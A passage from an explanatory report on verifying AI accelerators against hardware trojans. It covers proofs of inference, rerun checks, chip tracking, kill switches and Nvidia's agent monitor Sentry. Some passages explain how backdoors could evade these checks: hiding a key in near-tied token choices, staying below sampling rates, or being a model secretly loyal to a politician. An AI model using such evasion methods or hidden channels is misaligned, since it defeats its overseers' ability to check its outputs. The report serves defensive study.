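| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Let D = C − AB be the error. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d·rⱼ + (terms that don't depend on rⱼ).

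Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so whatever the rest of the list contains, at least one of the two values gives a nonzero sum and exposes the error. The two values are equally likely, so a wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, or about 69 billion when n = 4,096. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3n² multiplications. Twenty rounds take about 1 billion, 68 times fewer than the standard method, and a wrong answer passes all of them with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or less than one in a million.

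The chip must not have access to r before it returns C, or it could produce an error that cancels out in the check. The guarantee also holds only for exact arithmetic. Rounding can make a chip that works correctly fail the check, so the checker has to allow a small difference, and errors smaller than that can pass.

### A small checker beside a large chip

*Slalom* (2018) applies this test to neural networks. A program in a protected part of a processor, such as an SGX enclave, sends the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU and checks the results. It computes the other steps itself and uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic exact.

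The test needs a change for language models, which often multiply one list of activations x by a fixed n × n weight matrix W. Computing y = xW takes only n² multiplications, and computing Wr for a new secret list r takes just as many, so choosing a new r for each test would save nothing. Instead, the checker can choose r in advance, compute Wr once, and compare x(Wr) with yr for every later token. With n = 4,096 and 20 secret lists, each check takes about 164,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

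Such a checker should work well against the traffic-sign trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built. Their chip multiplies an input x by W + δ instead of W, so the result is wrong by xδ, probably on many images without a sticker too.

The checker needs the chip's raw sums, though, and must itself pass the numbers from one layer to the next. Otherwise a chip could do every multiplication correctly but overwrite a few activations between layers, as in the divided backdoor that Amgain and colleagues designed. The owner also has to trust the checker. An SGX enclave is a weak choice if an attacker can reach the server, because cheap circuit boards can break its memory protection.

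A buyer who distrusts advanced foundries could have everything made under trusted control, but the result might be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead that an untrusted foundry make a fast chip that returns each answer with a proof that it is correct, while a separate trusted chip or processor only verifies the proof. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original calculations understated the scheme's overhead because they ignored precomputation, the preparatory work done before any checking starts.

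### Proofs that one processor core can check

Freivalds' test requires the checker to hold the weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A cryptographic proof of inference lets anyone check an answer without the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model gives that answer.

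The proof treats the whole run as equations between whole numbers. For a matrix product, the verifier picks random lists u and v and reduces the claim about all n² entries of C to a single number:

uCv = Σₖ (uA)ₖ(Bv)ₖ

A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the sum on the right without adding up its n terms. Each round of questions halves the number of terms, so n = 4,096 takes 12 rounds. The last question is about A and B at one random point, and the commitments force the prover to answer it honestly. Steps that aren't multiplications, such as activation functions, become lookups in fixed tables.

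A tampered chip may compute a wrong answer, but it has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof that the answer is correct. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists problems that such proofs address, including an attacker who tampers with a model's output and a routing service that secretly substitutes another model.

Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors, even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times of 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2, depending on the model's size, with 32 processor threads.

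Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights on one H100. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describe other systems published the same month. The last column of the table shows how many times more computing a proof takes than the answer.

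| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds | Not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second | 17–21 seconds | 72–94 times |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 41–50 times |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | About 570 seconds for one reply | 11 seconds | About 103 times |

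Sable's overhead looks lower than FlashProve's partly because Solberg compares Sable with a slower way of running the model. Compared with a fast commercial setup, Sable's overhead is about 90 times. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an occasional important decision but not for every message to a chatbot.

For hardware security, the checking time matters most. One processor core can check a Sable proof in 19 seconds, and one thread can check a FlashProve proof in about 21 seconds. An owner could therefore check the proofs on a small, old processor from a supplier they trust, while any number of untrusted GPUs produced the answers and proofs.

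The proof usually arrives too late to stop a wrong answer from being used. At its reported speed, FlashProve takes nearly four minutes to prove a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each. A chatbot service could investigate a wrong answer afterwards, but a self-driving car that misread a stop sign would already have driven past it.

The exact proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, whose outputs can differ from the original's. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, although for the newer Qwen3 models its scores on two reasoning and knowledge tests were within 1.7 points of the originals'. FlashProve's version picks a different token at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. A provider who wants its answers proved has to serve the whole-number version, since a proof about a different calculation doesn't show that the user's answer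 was computed correctly.

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, but about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct all the model's weights, so Sable suits only open models. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard.

### Proving only part of the work

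Several systems save time by checking randomly chosen parts of a calculation. The prover first commits to all the intermediate results, so it can't change them after learning which parts the verifier picked. In *VeriLLM* (2025), verifiers rerun the model at unpredictable positions and compare the results with the committed ones. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol that checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. Committing to a whole run takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds.

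These methods are suited to catching a provider who cheats on a large scale, for example by running a smaller model, but they are much weaker against a trojan that changes a few values. If one block of work in 160 is wrong, a verifier that checks five at random has about a 3% chance of picking the bad one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves sampled layers of models with up to 70 billion weights, does not claim that checking a few layers authenticates a whole answer.

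FlashProve-Next accepts ordinary floating-point results and checks samples of them within a rounding tolerance, so a provider doesn't have to serve a special version of the model. But at the default settings, its guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope, and a typical backdoor makes only small changes.

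### Rerunning requests on another maker's chips

An operator can check a chip's results without proofs by rerunning some requests on a different kind of chip. If the operator picks those requests at random after the original chip has answered, the chip can't return correct results only for the requests that will be checked.

Suppose a backdoor acts on a share p of requests and the operator reruns m of them. The chance of rerunning at least one affected request is

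1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

A backdoor that acts once in a million requests would produce about ten bad answers a day in a service that handles 10 million requests daily. Rerunning 1% of requests, or 100,000 a day, gives a 9.5% chance of catching at least one bad answer that day and about a 95% chance over a month, during which the backdoor would act about 300 times.

Making the trigger rarer delays detection but doesn't change the average number of bad answers the chip gives before the operator catches one. An operator who reruns 1% of requests catches one bad answer in a hundred on average, so an attacker who needs the backdoor only once has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

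A second machine can rerun everything faster than the first because it already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens together, as a model does with a prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. A complete second check would therefore take less computation than generating the answers, and far less than proving them correct.

### How much disagreement to allow

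The checker feeds in the original answer and tests whether each token was a reasonable choice given the text before it. Comparing the two machines' answers word for word wouldn't work, because even chips that haven't been tampered with round differently. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens in two Llama models. At 0.4%, a 300-token answer has about a 70% chance of at least one change, and everything after that change may differ too.

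*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) proposes that the provider send a compact record of the model's final activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the record contains the positions and values of the 128 largest activations. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier recalculates the activations and accepts small differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms across several types of GPU.

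Karvonen and colleagues object that its single threshold misses minor changes such as quantisation, so the perfect score probably depends on which changes the tests included. Their more basic objection is that a matching record shows that the model would have these activations when reading the text, but not that it generated the text. A trojan that altered the scores in the last step, like the one Ahmed and colleagues built into an image accelerator, could replace a word and the record would still match.

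Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. Language models usually pick words partly at random, but the provider and verifier can agree on the random numbers in advance. The verifier then computes a total for each possible token i:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The model should pick the token with the highest total, so the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest one.

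In an invented example, the verifier's totals are 9.41 for "safe", 9.40 for "secure" and 4.10 for "broken". Rounding could explain why a provider wrote "secure", whose total is 0.01 below the highest, but not "broken", whose total is 5.31 below it.

In practice, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues average the differences over many tokens and use runs on trusted machines to set the alarm threshold. With 300 tokens, this method distinguished 4-bit models from the originals with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means every batch from a 4-bit model scores worse than every batch from the original. A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

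A backdoor may change only one word of an answer, whereas quantisation affects all of it. After a chip forces a model to write "I don't like", the rest of the sentence may follow naturally, so the checker might find only one odd token. One token that is off by 5 adds 0.000005 to an average over a million tokens. A search for tampering should therefore examine the token with the largest difference in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried scores that give more weight to rare large differences and found modest gains in some cases.

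Using different hardware for the check also widens the tolerance. Accepting both A100 and H200 results for Qwen3-30B-A3B as honest made it harder to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. This complicates the search for trojans, because the machines least likely to share a trojan are also the ones that round most differently.

A trojan could use that tolerance to send messages. When two words have nearly equal scores, the trojan could choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. If each answer had three such positions, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in 86 answers, each of which would pass the check.

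### Predicting every bit

An exact comparison would close this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that Nvidia GPUs usually repeat their results down to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of requests handled at once stay the same. Most of these stay fixed while a service runs, so the operator only has to record the number of requests at each step. The exception was a software routine, used for some compressed models, that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

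Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces how four types of Nvidia GPU round their results. It correctly predicted the bits of a complete pass through Qwen3-4B. An operator can therefore use another company's processor to check an Nvidia chip and treat any difference as a warning. An ordinary processor will be far slower than a GPU, so this method is better suited to checking samples of a busy service's traffic than all of it.

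The program isn't fully independent of the chips it checks. Nvidia's circuits approximate some functions, such as exponentials, in ways that differ slightly from the mathematical standard. Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to the real circuits and stored their outputs, which fill a 4-gigabyte table for one function. If a malicious design always returned a wrong value for a certain input, the table would list that value as correct. A trojan triggered by a longer pattern would still make the chip's results differ from the program's.

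### Diverse double-compiling

In 2005, the programmer David A. Wheeler presented diverse double-compiling, a response to Thompson's corrupted compiler that combines independent tools with exact comparison. He developed the method further in a 2009 dissertation.

Suppose someone distrusts a compiler, P, but has its source code. They first compile the source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program's machine code differs from P's because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do what the source describes. They then use this program to compile the same source again. If P's maker built it from that source without hidden alterations, the second result should match P bit for bit. If P contains Thompson's hidden alterations, the second result will differ from P, unless the unrelated compiler also contains them.

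The method needs only one comparison because Thompson's trap has to act when the compiler compiles its own source, or it would disappear from the next version. Wheeler therefore knew which input to try. A trojan in an accelerator doesn't need to copy itself, so its trigger can be an input that the checker never tries, and the operator has to keep comparing results for as long as the chip is in use.

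The owner of a compiler also learns more from a match than the owner of a chip does. A match shows that the program corresponds to its source, which people can read for malicious code. Agreement between two chips on a model's answer shows that the answer follows from the weights, but nobody can read the weights that way.

### Tampering that leaves the result correct

A chip can compute every answer correctly and still leak secrets through its power use or timing. Verifying a proof of the result or repeating the computation on a second machine doesn't reveal the leak, because both methods check only the result.

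A model with a harmful aim in its weights also passes these checks. Lamerton and Roger's model, which is secretly loyal to a politician, would behave the same way on every machine that runs it correctly, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that its answers came from the agreed weights. Song describes another example, the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so the proof is valid even though the model does very little computation.

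Rerunning can catch a divided backdoor, but only if the trigger appears in a request that the operator reruns.

Comparing two machines' results fails if both machines have the same flaw and respond to the same trigger. Buying from two chip companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the companies may use the same foundry, design software or supplier of circuit blocks. The checking program can have flaws too. FlashProve includes a second verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But according to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

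An old processor that can't secretly receive new instructions would make a good checker. If it predates the model, nobody could have designed its circuits to recognise that model's weights. It would need only enough speed to verify a proof or rerun a sample.

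## Recorded cases, disputed accusations and built-in controls

How much an owner should spend on such checks depends partly on what has happened outside the laboratory. The table grades four cases that come up repeatedly in arguments about tampered hardware. A case is documented if there is direct evidence for it, disputed if the two sides agree on some facts but not on their meaning, and unsupported if the accuser has published nothing that others could check.

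| Case | Allegation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interception, revealed in 2014 | A spy agency put implants in equipment during shipping | Documented |
| ProASIC3, 2012 | A chip has a secret access function | Disputed |
| Supermicro, 2018 | Spies added tiny chips to server boards | Unsupported |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | An AI chip may allow tracking and remote shutdown | Unsupported |

None of these cases shows a malicious circuit in an AI accelerator, and Amgain and colleagues knew of no widespread incidents. This is weak reassurance because a well-made trojan would be hard to notice.

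### Equipment intercepted in transit

In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to surveillance targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box from the American network equipment maker Cisco. One implant first contacted the agency's computers several months after installation.

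An NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 includes an implant for the start-up firmware of Dell servers. Like the firmware attacks described earlier, it could survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Cisco later began sending some equipment for sensitive customers to addresses with no obvious link to the buyer, to make the shipments harder to identify.

The agency could open a finished product, so it did not need to corrupt a chip factory. It wanted to spy on networks, not to change the results of a calculation. But AI servers are shipped the same way, and someone who opened the box could install altered firmware or one of the circuit boards that break memory encryption.

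### The ProASIC3 debate

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported an undocumented function in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that its American maker sold for military and industrial use. They sent commands through the chip's test port and used side-channel measurements to extract a secret key that unlocked the function. With the key, someone connected to that port could read or change a configuration that customers believed was protected. The researchers called the function a backdoor and argued that no update could remove it, because it was in the silicon.

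The maker, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any feature for bypassing customers' security. It said the chip had an internal function for factory tests and failure analysis, which was disabled in shipped devices unless the customer enabled it with a passcode. The security researcher Robert Graham also thought a leftover debugging function was the most likely explanation, and pointed out that no evidence supported early reports blaming China.

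The two sides agree that the chip has a test facility, but disagree about how well it was locked and whether it should be called a backdoor. Graham's explanation of its purpose seems more plausible, since chipmakers need some way to test their products. But an attacker who obtains the key can still use a function intended only for testing to gain privileged access and, for example, copy a customer's configuration.

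### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the story, the chips gave the attackers access through the servers' baseboard management controllers.

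Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's original story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer follow-up in 2021, but neither story included a physical sample or a technical analysis that outsiders could check.

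The attack Bloomberg described is feasible. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of tools to solder a cheap chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and take control of the device. His demonstration does not show that anyone attacked Supermicro this way.

A more recent Supermicro case involves a reported charge of smuggling, not hardware tampering. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that US prosecutors indicted one of the company's co-founders in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

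### China's accusation against the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator alleged serious security problems and asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Its notice gave no technical evidence from an H20, such as a circuit analysis, firmware or measurements.

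Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader argument against building in such controls. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that encrypted phone calls while keeping a spare key for the authorities. Nvidia's denial is not proof either, because outsiders can't inspect the full design.

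In August 2025, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause production. In January 2026, China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The approval suggests that Beijing either didn't consider a backdoor likely or thought the risk worth taking. Bargaining over trade could therefore plausibly be part of the reason for the earlier accusation.

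By December, the pressure on sales came from Washington. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that a US defence bill would block exports of chips above a performance threshold to companies from China and other countries of concern. Officials would not be able to change the threshold for 18 months. Shipments to China and Macau of less powerful chips that still need a licence would be capped at 50% of the number supplied to US customers.

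### How a chip can show where it is

The same bill includes a version of the proposal that the Chinese regulator had pointed to. The idea is to let exporters check whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key, as it does in attestation. The server measures the time until the reply arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, so

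d ≤ v·t / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

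A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler needs the chip's key, so that another computer near the server can answer in its place. The check therefore depends on how well that key is protected. It also can't detect a customer in one country who rents a chip in another. The defence bill covers such rentals separately, by requiring a licence for large-scale remote access.

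Chip tracking doesn't require a new circuit if the chip already has a key and firmware that can use it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had told him, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

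### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. His office's *Chip Security Act* (2025) presents chip security mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling and to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the *Chip Security Act* page on wtfvote.us lists the result as 42 to 0.

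In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip measures expected in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

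A senior House Republican released the US House of Representatives' defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. It runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Busan Ilbo confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and requires a way to verify whether exported data-centre AI chips have been diverted. The Senate and the president still had to approve it, so the act was not yet law.

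The wording that Huizenga offered for the bill in June, US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the scheme would work, although negotiators may have changed details since. The Commerce Department would recommend mechanisms within 210 days of the act becoming law, propose rules within 270 days and require the mechanisms within a year. It could choose among:

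- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US company, or another approved organisation, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed location checks using software or firmware
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The first two options involve no signal from the chip. The amendment also covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, exempts those in the United States, and puts no duty on a foundry that only manufactures someone else's design.

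Under one clause relevant to critics of hidden controls, nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. However, the clause doesn't plainly forbid such requirements. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms later, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could require some of them. Before requiring any, it would have to examine whether they introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

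Some supporters of the act think it has become too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year. Rehman also wants inspections to be random, because a buyer who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The June amendment loosened the committee's version further. In March, the bill obliged the final rules to require reports when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's legal location, but the June text says only that the rules "may" include that requirement.

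### Licences and off switches

Some proposals would let someone stop a chip as well as check its location. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorisation. According to Scribner, versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

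Such a chip could require a signed licence that covers 30 days or a set amount of computing, and stop working when the licence runs out. Unlike a shutdown command, an expiring licence would still stop the chip if an attacker disconnected it from the network. But a long failure of the licensing service would also disable honest customers' chips. Shorter licences would stop a stolen chip sooner but leave less time to repair the service.

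Congress has also considered a bill that applies to models rather than chips. The bipartisan bill, from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). Incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, would be exempt.

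An order like that needs a mechanism to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that companies can build one at several levels, from electrical power to network connections and software. At each level, the action can be narrow or broad, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. The person able to act may not work for the model's developer or owner. Officials would therefore have to work out where an incident came from, find the least disruptive way to stop it and contact whoever controls that mechanism. If an agent had escaped without the operator's knowledge, officials might need several broad measures at once.

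Nvidia announced a narrower control in September 2026. Its Sentry system monitors what AI agents do from the BlueField-4, a separate processor in the server, so an agent can't simply switch it off. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to go beyond its permitted files, tools or network connections. Lacsina describes the system as a safety net for predetermined boundaries, not a universal off switch.

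Sentry would probably help if a tampered GPU made an agent try to copy files to a forbidden address. It would do little about a GPU that made a coding agent write insecure programs, because the agent is allowed to write programs. A monitor from Nvidia is also less useful to an owner who suspects Nvidia's supply chain.

### A control that someone else could use

Supporters argue that physical controls can enforce rules that contracts and ordinary software can't. A buyer can break a promise not to resell a chip, or delete a monitoring program from a server they control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that without location checks, US officials must choose between restricting exports, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, and approving more exports, which lets smugglers obtain more chips. It says the checks would protect privacy and not enable government surveillance.

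The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could compromise the systems the chips power. A case in Greece gives this worry some support. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister, by using functions built into the company's telephone switches for lawful police wiretaps. Such functions were well known in the industry, but that didn't prevent their misuse.

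But the danger depends on what the control can do. Someone who steals the key for one chip's location check can lie about where that chip is, while stealing the key that signs shutdown orders for a million chips could let them stop all of them. The designers could reduce this risk by requiring, for example, three of five organisations to sign each order. They could also let the chip's owner see every order, which would at least expose misuse.

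A control channel could also deliver replacement weights to a trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built. If every chip regularly accepted licences from outside, a corrupt designer could hide extra data in them and have a concealed circuit read it. Inspectors would see only the messages they expected. A location check needs far less incoming data, but its random numbers could also carry a short message.

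| Function | Who knows about it | Who holds the key | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious circuit | The attacker | The attacker | Nobody, until someone finds it |
| ProASIC3 test facility | The maker, and the public since 2012 | The customer, according to Microsemi, but researchers extracted a key | Specialists with laboratory equipment |
| Timed location check | The public | Each chip holds its own | Outsiders, if the maker publishes the firmware and the method |
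| Operating licence | The public | Whoever signs the licences | Outsiders, if the maker publishes the design and a record of orders |

Disclosure makes a function easier to examine, as with the open roots of trust, but it doesn't protect the key. A disclosed shutdown control could be more dangerous than a small undisclosed test function if many more people could gain control of it or its effects were much greater.

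The H20 dispute also shows a political drawback of built-in controls. Chinese officials used a public American proposal as grounds for suspecting a chip designed before the proposal became law. If the United States requires controls in exported chips, foreign buyers will have better reason to ask what else those controls can do, and Nvidia will find it harder to give a simple denial.

### Factories at home and a second supplier

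Governments often respond to supply-chain fears by trying to make chips at home or in factories they trust. The US Department of Defense has run a trusted foundry programme since the early 2000s, at first mainly with IBM. It vets factories and their staff, which makes it harder for an employee to alter a layout or swap a chip. But advanced factories need far more orders than a defence ministry can place. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories in 2015 and stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so the programme's main supplier could not make a leading AI accelerator.

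Newer chips are now produced commercially in the United States. In October 2025, Nvidia and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC presented the first wafer made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. At the time, the silicon still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and someone could intercept it on the long journey. Domestic production also doesn't remove a trojan that is already in the design, and it protects only the country where the factory is. The NSA's interceptions give buyers elsewhere a reason to distrust American equipment.

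Split manufacturing is meant to let chip designers use an advanced foundry without trusting it fully. One factory makes the transistors and lowest wires, and a trusted one adds the upper wires, so the first doesn't receive the complete circuit. But design tools place connected parts close together to save wire, and researchers showed in 2013 that an attacker could use this to work out most of the missing connections. The two factories must also align their work precisely, which is harder on newer chips.

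Buying from several suppliers is more practical, but it helps only if the owner uses the chips to check one another. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 1% chance of delivering tampered chips, independently of the other. The chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%,

almost twice the risk of buying from one. The chance that both have is 0.01%, and even then the two trojans would have to give the same wrong answer to the same input to pass a comparison. An owner who sends half the work to each supplier and compares nothing therefore makes it more likely that some of the chips are bad, though a bad supplier would affect only half of the answers. Comparison brings the larger benefit, as long as the two suppliers' risks really are independent.
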